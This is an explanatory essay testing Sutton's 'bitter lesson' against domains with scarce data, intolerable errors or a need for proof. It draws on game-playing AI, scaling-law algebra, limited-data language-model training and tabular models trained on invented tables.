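# Does the bitter lesson hold where data is scarce or errors are intolerable?

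## What the bitter lesson says and which domains are in question

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that use more and more computation have eventually beaten methods built on what people know about a problem. Richard Sutton named it in his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

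The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Six years later, the economist Brad DeLong asked in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) how wide a range of problems search and learning can handle, and what people should do about the rest. Three kinds of domain are obvious candidates for the rest: those with little data, those where a single failure is a disaster, and those where only a proof shows that an answer is right.

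### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. During a project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so about the only way to do better is to add knowledge of the domain, such as rules of thumb or a model of how experts think. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, Sutton writes, far more computation becomes available. Programs that can use it then overtake the others. Computer chess gives a sense of the pace. The chips in Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess machine, each searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, their designer, Hsu (1999), estimated that a new design on a newer manufacturing process could reach about 30 million, perhaps enough for a desktop computer to beat the world champion.

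*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that hand-written rules dominated early AI because scarce memory, processing power and data forced people to simplify drastically.

Sutton condenses the history into four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
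3. In the long run it stops paying off, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton grants that built-in knowledge works at first. His claim is about the long run, and he gives no general figure for how long that is.

In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search means working through many possible moves or candidate answers and keeping the best, and learning means adjusting a program in light of examples or experience. Sutton advises building in only such methods and letting them discover the complexity of the world, because they can find "good approximations" to it. An approximation is good enough for playing Go, but it is less clear whether it is good enough for running a reactor.

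### Some terms from machine learning

In machine learning, people write a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and let a training procedure set those numbers instead of writing out the program's behaviour rule by rule. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple operations. The training data are the examples the model learns from, and each often has a label giving the right answer, such as the word "pedestrian" for a photograph. The loss measures how wrong the model is on those examples, and training reduces it through many small changes to the parameters. Compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train the model and to run it.

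AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, makes a good example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give its loss as

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

For each board position the network outputs v, its estimate of the final result, and p, a probability for each possible move. The actual result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, so (z − v)² grows as the estimate gets further from the result. A search from the same position produces another set of move probabilities, π, and −πᵀ log p is large when p is low for moves that have high probability in π. The last term penalises large network parameters θ, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to bishops or pawns, and the same loss was used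 for all three games.

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning method that makes it prefer some solutions before it sees any data. The standard example is convolution, in which a network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so a network that has learned to spot an eye in one corner can also spot one in another. Some such assumption is unavoidable, so the question is how much to assume. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) explains that, under the "no free lunch" theorem, without assumptions about where the data come from, no learning algorithm can beat all others across all possible tasks.

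### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search on special hardware. Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue also drew on such understanding. Silver, Hubert and colleagues group it with programs that judge positions by features grandmasters had handcrafted. AlphaZero, twenty years later, is a cleaner case. It started from random play and trained on 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so learning had replaced much of the search that Deep Blue needed in 1997.

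Go followed the same course later. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0. A network of the same design trained on expert games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within a day. Search still mattered a great deal. In a larger version that trained for 40 days, the network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and 5,185 with search. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins three games in four.

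Sutton's example from speech recognition is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and infer the most likely sequence from the sound. Sutton writes that the statistical methods won, but Harpy, one of the two best systems at the end, combined the two approaches. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy's designers compared an earlier knowledge-based system with a Markov one, then kept a network of states but dropped the transition probabilities. Harpy followed only the few most promising paths through that network in parallel. It is therefore better evidence for search than for statistical methods, which took decades more to dominate the field.

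Early vision programs looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (solid shapes that approximate the parts of an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of distinctive image patches). In 2012 AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, far outperformed all earlier methods on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Modern vision networks still have a little human knowledge built in. Sutton notes that they keep only convolution and certain invariances from the older ideas.

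### What these cases share

All four had plenty to learn from. Speech and vision systems had huge collections of recordings and images, and game-playing systems could practise using only compute. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used them to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game was over and to score it. The rules of a game are an exact simulator of that game, and few other things have one. Sutton now stresses this point. Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the pair's view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator.

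The ability to generate data through self-play also changes how useful built-in knowledge is. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero's designers turned each position into eight. AlphaZero's designers did not use this symmetry, yet AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games, against 4.9 million for its opponent, and the programs differed in other ways, so the match does not isolate the value of the symmetry. The result is consistent with the idea that knowledge that saves data is of little use when more data can be generated freely. The same knowledge might be very useful where no one can generate more.

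Success was measured by averages, such as a rating, a match score, or the share of words or images a system gets right, and mistakes did little harm. AlphaZero lost eight of its 100 games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and Silver and colleagues reasonably call the result convincing. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in brakes.

AlphaZero even relies on this tolerance internally. Its network's evaluations of positions contain errors, but its search averages over many evaluations, so the errors tend to cancel out and no single evaluation has to be right. In a mathematical proof, one false step invalidates the whole argument.

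### General, engineered and hybrid methods

A general method, mainly search or learning, improves with more computation and contains little knowledge of the domain. In an engineered method, such as a physics simulator or a hand-written controller, people specify the behaviour from their knowledge of the domain. A hybrid combines learned and engineered parts, such as a network with a built-in symmetry or a learned system that proposes proofs for a separate program to check.

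Search counts as a general method, even though a program that only searches learns nothing, because the procedure is much the same for any problem. The program lists the options, follows them, scores where they lead and keeps the best. People have to supply the rules and a way of scoring, and extra computation lets the program look further. AlphaZero used the same search in chess, shogi and Go, with one setting adjusted for the typical number of legal moves.

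"General" describes the method, not the system it produces. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, but one algorithm can train networks for both games. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction between knowing about a domain and specialising in it. As computation grows, the builders of a protein-folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still gains from working on proteins alone. By the same reasoning, training a network only on weather records is a general method if its designers built in little knowledge of weather.

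Large language models, which learn to predict text, are harder to classify. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that they clearly exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. They count as general methods in this report because they learn that knowledge from training data rather than having it built into their design. Sutton's concern that such data can run out still applies.

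### Three kinds of domain

A domain is data-scarce when too few relevant examples exist, or are affordable, to learn the task from them alone. A domain with millions of records is still data-scarce if almost none of them show the event in question.

A domain is error-intolerant when one failure does so much harm that whether a system is acceptable depends on its failure rate, not its average performance. Some risk of failure can still be acceptable. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on the use, so the same aircraft has different tolerable risks in commercial and military service. It can also be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million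 flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

A domain is proof-required when only a proof, and no number of successful trials, can show that an answer is correct. For example, a statement about every whole number may hold for the first trillion and fail for the next one.

These conditions are independent. A program that screens patients for a rare disease and refers possible cases for a laboratory test may have only a few hundred confirmed cases to learn from, but the test catches wrong referrals, so the domain is data-scarce and still fairly forgiving. A web-scale payment system produces more transaction records than anyone could use, yet a fault that sends money to the wrong accounts can be ruinous even if it is very rare. For an open problem in number theory, a computer can generate unlimited numerical examples and a failed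 attempt wastes only time, but only a proof can resolve the problem. Control of a new type of reactor combines two of the conditions, since the design has no operating history and a serious failure would be catastrophic.

| Domain | Data-scarce | Error-intolerant | Proof-required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's four cases | No | No | No |
| Referring possible rare-disease patients for a test | Yes | No | No |
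| Web-scale payments | No | Yes | No |
| An open problem in number theory | No | No | Yes |
| Control of a new reactor | Yes | Yes | No |

The reactor has a "No" in the last column because engineers can prove things about parts of such systems, but they must show that the risk of the whole is tolerably low, and they do that with many kinds of evidence. Number theory is stricter about what counts as an answer, but it may suit general methods better. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is "more like standard planning", whereas the empirical world has to be learned. Proof has exact rules, as Go does, and a program can try and fail as often as its compute allows, neither of which is true of a reactor.

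## The argument, premise by premise

Sutton argues from history and never lays out premises and a conclusion. But for the pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision to carry over to a new domain, something like these five claims has to be true there:

1. Compute keeps getting cheaper.
2. General methods turn extra compute into better performance without hitting an early ceiling.
3. Knowledge that people build in gives a method a head start but does not make it improve faster.
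4. The performance that researchers measure is what the domain needs.
5. The past cases are a fair sample.

Scarce data threatens premises 2 and 3. A learner that has used up its examples may stop improving however much compute it gets, and built-in knowledge is worth more when it makes up for missing examples. Premise 4 is the weak point in error-intolerant domains, because average accuracy can rise for years while rare, disastrous failures remain too frequent. Premise 4 is also in doubt in domains that require proof, but premise 2 may hold well there, because a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules, can check every attempt. All three kinds of domain differ from the four historical cases, which puts premise 5 in doubt.

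### Is compute still getting cheaper?

Computation does get cheaper over several years. The research group Epoch AI tracks the price and performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Its *trends in gpu price performance* estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years. Its newer *chip performance per dollar* finds growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or a doubling every 1.7 years. That growth was uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

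Compute prices can also rise for a while. In 2026 the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract was 60% higher than a year before, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Another Nvidia GPU launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 and now lists at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Neither rise refutes premise 1, which concerns the trend over many years. Brooks does dispute that trend, arguing that Moore's law is slowing. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the bitter lesson, accepts that it is slowing but guesses that compute per unit of cost may still improve a millionfold over the next few decades.

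### Error curves and the crossover point

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about how error falls as compute grows. Researchers often describe this with a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = L0 + F·C^(−g)

Here L(C) is the error of a method that has used compute C. L0 is the floor, the error that remains however much compute people add. The scaling exponent g sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks, and F sets how high the curve starts. Each doubling of compute removes about 19% of the error above the floor when g = 0.3, and about 7% when g = 0.1. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) fits curves of this form to the errors of networks that predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms.

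Now compare an engineered method e with a general method g. "Engineered" can include hybrids here, since what matters is that people have built some knowledge in. If both floors are zero, the two errors are equal when

F_e·C^(−g_e) = F_g·C^(−g_g)

Dividing both sides by F_g and multiplying by C^(g_e) gives

F_e / F_g = C^(g_e − g_g)

and therefore the crossover point is

C* = (F_e / F_g)^(1/(g_e − g_g))

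According to the bitter lesson, the engineered method starts lower (F_e < F_g) but improves more slowly (g_e < g_g), so the general method passes it at C*.

The algebra shows a gap in premise 3. If built-in knowledge gives a head start but doesn't change the exponent, the curves never cross, and the engineered method stays ahead at equal compute. With both exponents at 0.3 and F_g four times F_e, the general method needs about 100 times as much compute to match its rival. Falling prices will eventually make that much compute affordable, but the rival gets the cheaper compute too. For the general method to overtake, built-in knowledge has to make the engineered method improve more slowly as compute grows. Sutton claims this in the third of the essay's four observations, arguing that built-in knowledge complicates methods and makes them less able to use more computation. The lesson therefore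 depends on a stronger premise than its common summary states, and that premise is easier to doubt.

### An invented example

If an engineered method has F_e = 0.2 and g_e = 0.1, and a general method has F_g = 0.8 and g_g = 0.3, they make errors 20% and 80% of the time at one unit of compute. The ratio F_e/F_g is 1/4 and 1/(g_e − g_g) is −5, so C* is (1/4)⁻⁵, or 1,024 units. Both methods have an error rate of 10% at that point. With more compute, the general method has the lower error rate.

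A factor of 1,024 is ten doublings, which would take about 17 years on a fixed budget at Epoch AI's recent rate. A leading AI company would need less time because its spending also grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, ten doublings take about five years.

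In this picture, the lesson can fail if the general method's error has a floor above what the domain requires. If the method can never get below 2% error and the domain demands 1%, no amount of compute is enough. A later section discusses how a fixed stock of data can create such a floor. The lesson can also fail if the general method has the smaller exponent. If the two exponents in the example were swapped, the curves would cross at about a thousandth of a unit, and the engineered method's lead would only widen after that.

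The last is a crossover beyond any compute that people can afford. Its position is extremely sensitive to the gap between the exponents, as the same example shows when only the general method's exponent changes:

| General method's exponent (engineered method: 0.10) | Crossover, in units of compute | Wait at a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,024 | 17 years |
| 0.20 | about 1 million | 34 years |
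| 0.12 | about 10³⁰ | 170 years |
| 0.10 | none | forever |

Real exponents come from fits to noisy data, often on small models, so an error of a few hundredths can change the forecast from a crossover soon to no crossover at all. For this reason alone, forecasts of a crossover should have wide error bars.

A method can also overtake its rival without being good enough. At the crossover in the original example, both methods are wrong one time in ten. If the domain tolerates only one error in a thousand, the general method needs nearly 5 billion units, which is 32 doublings or about 55 years at a fixed budget. From the crossover until then, it could match or beat its rival in every comparison and still make too many errors, which illustrates premise 4.

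### Can built-in knowledge change the exponent?

For a long time, the evidence suggested that better network designs reduce error but don't make it fall at a faster rate as training data grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found this pattern, with error following a power law in every domain it tested. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe the view that design doesn't change the rate as common, and say the bitter lesson has reinforced it.

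Newer results from Gundlach and colleagues complicate this. They compared transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Undoing several improvements made to the transformer since 2017 left the exponent almost unchanged, so those improvements act like a fixed multiplier on compute. But the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the gap widened with scale. This shows that design can change the exponent, although all of the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Because transformers contain no special knowledge of grammar, the experiment leaves open whether domain knowledge can also change the exponent.

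In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) prove a theorem about a learner that knows in advance that certain transformations leave the answer unchanged. If there are finitely many transformations, knowing them is like having that many times more examples. Knowing the eight rotations and reflections of a Go board, for example, is like having eight times as many examples, but it does not change the rate at which error falls as more are added. If the transformations form a continuous family, such as all rotations in three-dimensional space, the problem has fewer dimensions and error can fall faster with each added example. The theorem covers kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network, and it concerns data rather than compute. Still, it gives a principled reason to expect premise 3 to fail in some physical domains,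 and the exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured for molecules also suggest this.

### Were the past cases a fair sample?

Sutton introduces the four cases as prominent examples of researchers' "belated learning of this bitter lesson", so he picked them because general methods won. Such cases can illustrate a pattern, but they can't show how often it holds. To find that out, someone would have to list the domains where general and engineered methods competed, including those where the engineered method is still ahead, and count how many the general method won.

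Nielsen suggests some examples that the list leaves out. People built operating systems and pocket calculators from explicit rules, and human insight into algorithms has done far more than faster chips to improve the factoring of large whole numbers. One can object that these were never AI problems, but Nielsen replies that this defines the difficulty away, since "AI" then means whatever explicit rules handle badly. I think the factoring example still holds, but the operating-system example is weaker now that language models write code. A general method can produce engineered software, so the two categories are less distinct than they were.

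The winners also kept more human knowledge than the story suggests. One of the roughly 8,000 features that Deep Blue used to judge positions concerned a rook blocked by a pawn that may be able to capture an enemy pawn, and the machine's builders thought this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost badly to it. AlphaZero was given the rules of each game, and AlexNet had convolution built in. Brooks considers convolution the essence of such vision networks and says that making a network learn it from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

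The argument about convolution has a good reply. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how each patch relates to every other. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, recounts that it beat the best earlier systems after training on more than 300 million images. That is a real crossover, and it happened within a decade of AlexNet, but it took far more data than a data-scarce domain has. For a rare disease, there may be only a few thousand images.

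### When the knowledge is exact

The high-energy physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, has a more pointed objection. He says that some problems are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once people build in the symmetries. His example is lattice field theory, which calculates the behaviour of quantum fields on a grid of points. Learning without the symmetries seems to take far more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. If the increase is exponential, reaching the crossover would take more compute than anyone could afford. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically".

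That directly contradicts Sutton, who names symmetries among the things people should not build in, because the outside world is endlessly complex. His argument works well for vision, where nobody has an exact theory of what makes a chair look like a chair, and a hand-made approximation will eventually limit performance. But if a symmetry of a physical law is exactly true, more data will never correct it.

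The best reply is that even an exactly true assumption can hurt performance if it slows each step of training enough. Networks that respect rotations use specialised operations that are complex and computationally demanding, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge, and other researchers have found that plain networks can match them given enough compute and artificially rotated training examples. Whether the benefit of the assumption outweighs the slowdown has to be measured, and neither side can settle it by citing chess.

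### Human knowledge in the training data

Anna Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that language models, which look like the lesson's greatest success, may be close to the opposite. Rogers separates a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Even the soft reading leaves open whose knowledge counts. *The Bitter Lesson* discusses the knowledge that researchers build in but overlooks the knowledge of the people who wrote the training text.

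Rogers argues in an ICLR blog post that the analogy with games fails. A game program gets its data without human work, chooses where to practise, and receives information of uniform quality. Text has to be written by people first, and its quality depends on their incentives. Model-generated text has the same problem, because the model learned from people too. It can provide more examples of what a summary looks like, but no new facts to summarise. Brooks made a similar complaint about labelled images in 2019, calling it sleight of hand to move the human work into the data and then say that it has gone.

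A defender can fairly answer that this changes the subject, since the lesson is about what designers build into their systems. Rogers's objection therefore doesn't refute the essay, but it does limit where the success can be repeated. Language models were trained on an enormous written record that already existed, whereas anyone who wants to scale up a learner for a new reactor would first have to create the record.

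Rogers also argues that dependence on people is unavoidable where human knowledge is a large part of what the system models, as opposed to physics or abstract logic alone. That largely exempts mathematics. The prover AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems and received a verdict on each attempt in under a second.

### When feedback is slow

That figure for AlphaProof comes from *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). FIL stands for "feedback information loop", the time a system waits to find out whether its answer was right. The wait is very short for games and formal proofs, but can be weeks for a chemical synthesis. The hypothesis is that longer loops fundamentally limit purely data-driven methods. For example, a million one-hour checks, run one after another, would take 114 years.

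A system that runs k checks in parallel, each taking time τ, can complete M = kB/τ checks in total time B. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.001, that chance is 63% for a thousand checks and only 1% for ten. Expert knowledge that raised p to 0.1 would increase the chance for ten checks to 65%. However, a thousand laboratories working in parallel (k = 1,000) would cut the 114 years to six weeks, so in many domains the limit is money rather than time.

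The experiment is weaker than the argument. Rozanov and colleagues had language models write GPU kernels, small programs that must match a reference and preferably run faster, on 100 tasks where a check takes minutes. The baseline let a model revise its code repeatedly. The other version added prompts modelled on how a human expert debugs: get the code to compile, then to run, then to be correct, then to be fast. All six models in the main comparison produced more correct kernels with the prompts, and the best went from 21% to 33%, but the kernels' speed barely changed.

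But the length of the feedback loop never varied, so the results can't show that expert knowledge helps *more* when feedback is slower. The prompts also contained little expert knowledge, since they mostly told the model which stage had failed and to think carefully about it. One comparison favours the bitter lesson. The prompts raised a general-purpose Qwen model from 2% to 12% correct, while a version with extra training on code scored 22% without them and 23% with them. The extra data helped more than the prompts did, and once the model had it, the prompts made almost no difference. The hypothesis remains plausible but untested, especially for domains where nobody can get the extra data.

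### Can "in the long run" be refuted?

If the bitter lesson has no deadline, its defenders can answer every defeat with "not yet". Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean 5, 20 or 100 years, so it doesn't help someone choose a method today. Sutton's "slightly longer" than a typical project is little help either, because Sutton also writes that the wait in Go was 20 years longer than in chess.

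Error curves make the claim easier to challenge, because nobody has to wait for the long run. If the engineered method has lower error across a wide range of compute and an exponent at least as large, more compute won't let the general method catch up, provided the curves hold beyond the measured range. If the general method's error clearly leveled off above the required level, that would also count against it.

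The bitter lesson can still be defended on the ground that it is about general methods as a class, and somebody may invent a better one. A careful study of LSTMs in 2016 would have measured a scaling exponent that transformers later beat. No finite set of measurements can rule out a better method, so the unrestricted claim is hard to refute even in principle. A version that names the methods, the domain, the required error and a date can be refuted. The appropriate date depends on who is using the claim, since a crossover 17 years away doesn't help someone who must decide in five years whether a reactor may run.

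## What more compute can buy when data is scarce

Someone with little data but plenty of compute can use more compute to train on the same data, or train on data from elsewhere and hope that what the model learns carries over. How well either works depends on what the original data lacks.

### Four kinds of scarcity

Sometimes there are few examples at all. A typical cancer genomics study covers 10,000 genes but only 100 patients (Channing and Ghosh, 2025, *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*). Even if none of those genes were related to the disease, about 500 would pass a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate by chance.

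Sometimes there are plenty of examples but few labels. A hospital may have a huge archive of scans, only a few of which a specialist has labelled. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) lists expert labels for medical images among the expensive kinds of training data. A network can still learn what scans generally look like from the unlabelled ones.

A third kind of scarcity is a shortage of the cases that matter. For example, a bank with a million payment records might have only 100 examples of fraud.

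Finally, old data may no longer apply. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of prediction from tables, gives the example of two people with the same payment records. Alice looks for fraud among past payments, so she can test a model on randomly chosen rows. Bob wants to stop future fraud, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by then, so he has to test a model on payments made after all those it learned from.

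### Training harder on the same text

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use to train language models quadruples each year. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how good a language model can get if text is limited and compute is not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word) so that they could train with far more compute than is usual for so little text.

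The standard recipe is to train on the same text several times and use a bigger network, but both soon stop helping. After too many passes, a network with 300 million parameters began to overfit, which means that it fitted the quirks of its training text and its loss on new text rose. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss the standard recipe reached was 3.75. Loss here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Since e^3.75 is about 43, a loss of 3.75 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among 43 equally likely tokens.

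The first remedy was more weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The usual setting is 0.1. For the two largest networks the best setting was 3.2, about 30 times stronger. Once Kim and colleagues tuned it for each size, bigger networks were always better, and the loss followed

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

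where N is the number of parameters in billions. The floor is 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters the second term is already below 0.04, so an infinitely large network would be barely better than the largest one they trained.

The second remedy was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same text. Three networks of 300 million parameters were enough to beat the 3.43 floor. Making more passes through the text and using less weight decay made each network overfit more but improved the ensemble.

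| Recipe, on the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best result | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger network with tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more networks of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more networks, each ever larger | 3.17 |

All but the first of these are estimates of where a fitted curve levels off.

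### Why a lower loss is worth five times the data

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. To work this out, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve for each recipe:

L(D) = E + A/D^α

Here D is the amount of text. The exponent α came out between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three recipes they compared, and E between 1.89 and 1.96. If α and E are the same for the standard recipe (s) and the combined one (c), the standard recipe needs k times as much text, where

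A_s/(kD)^α = A_c/D^α, and therefore k = (A_s/A_c)^(1/α)

With E at about 1.9, the combined recipe cuts the excess loss from 1.85 to 1.27, a ratio of 1.46. Raising 1.46 to the power 1/0.235 gives about 5, so the recipe lowers the loss as much as about five times as much text would. The multiple is large because extra text reduces the loss slowly. Doubling the text removes only about 15% of the excess, so removing a third takes more than two doublings.

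The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large networks, but the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, was as good as having 3.75 times the data. The final model doesn't have to be huge either. A single network of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The approach also worked on a more practical task. An ensemble of eight, built from an existing language model and trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens.

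This is good evidence for the bitter lesson, because weight decay and ensembles contain no knowledge of grammar, yet they turned compute into the equivalent of several times more data. But the exponent hardly changed, so the extra compute multiplied the effective amount of data by a roughly constant factor, as the eight symmetries of a Go board do.

A floor remains because all the networks learn from the same text. They start from different random parameters and see the text in a different order, so they make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels many of those. It can't cancel mistakes that they all make because the text lacks some fact. Still, the table has four different floors for the same text, so the floor also depends on the training recipe, and a better recipe may go below 3.17.

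### A scaling law for limited data

The scaling law in the previous section had a single resource, compute. Bryant and Liu's version separates the number of parameters N, the number of distinct examples D, and the total number of examples seen in training T, counting repeats:

L = E + (B − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

B is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources. The quantity h measures how far the model is from that ideal. Its first term is large when the network is too small, its second when training is too short, and its third when the network is so large relative to its data that it overfits.

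With unlimited training the second term disappears. As N grows, the first term falls and the third rises, so there is a best size in between. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

N* = (αa·D^δ/(γc))^(1/(α+γ))

and putting this back into h gives its smallest value:

h* = a·(1 + α/γ)·N*^(−α), which is proportional to D^(−αδ/(α+γ))

That last expression doesn't depend on compute, and only more distinct examples lower the floor. In an experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best model size was about 250,000 parameters.

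Bryant and Liu tested the law by using it to predict the results of large training runs from smaller ones. Its predictions had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, which covered language, images and a physics simulation.

Bryant and Liu's law seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that bigger was always better, because Bryant and Liu hold the training recipe fixed as N grows, while Kim and colleagues retuned weight decay at each size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) helps reconcile the two. In its experiments on hundreds of language models with up to a billion parameters, strong weight decay cut overfitting by about 70%. The third term therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and if a bigger network does worse, it is worth retuning before blaming the data. Under both laws, the loss still has a floor when D is fixed.

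The best number of times to repeat the data also varies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that a familiar rule of four passes holds only for medium-sized models of around 3 billion parameters. The recommended number falls as model size and the number of tokens per parameter increase.

### Practising on invented tables

The other option is to get data from elsewhere, and prediction from small tables is the clearest success. A hospital might have a table with one row per patient, columns for age and test results, and a last column saying who developed a disease. For years the default method was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They learn from that one table alone. TabPFN, a family of models from the company Prior Labs, first practises on millions of invented tables. It works like this:

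1. A program draws a random network of causes and effects. Each variable is a random function of the variables that cause it, often with some noise.
2. The program generates rows from this network, keeps some variables as columns and picks one as the answer to predict. It may also delete some cells, because real tables have gaps.
3. A neural network receives all the rows but only some of the answers. It outputs probabilities for the hidden answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make the true answers more probable.
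4. The program throws the table away and makes another. After millions of tables, training stops and the parameters stay fixed.
5. A user gives the network a real table with some answers missing. The network fills them in with a single calculation, without any further training.

In step 5 the network approximates a standard formula from Bayesian statistics:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ)·p(φ | D) dφ

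D is now the labelled part of the table, x is a new row, y is its answer, and φ is one process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighting each by how well it fits the labelled rows and by its prior, which is how common it was among the invented tables.

Suppose only two processes are possible and they are equally common. In one, 90% of people with a certain symptom have the disease, and in the other 20% do. With no patient data, the predicted chance that someone with the symptom has the disease is 55%. If the table has three people with the symptom and all of them have the disease, the first process is about 91 times as likely as the second (0.9³ against 0.2³), and the prediction rises to 89%. Three examples are enough here because the prior allows only two processes.

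### How well it works, and where trees still win

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its model, released in May, beat tuned ensembles of the three leading boosted-tree programs in over 80% of comparisons on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real tables. A version that uses more compute on each prediction won over 93%. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, trained on about 35 million invented tables, also clearly beat heavily tuned boosted trees. Training took only 24.5 days on a single H100 chip. With 16 labelled rows, the model beat untuned older methods and two large language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-112B.

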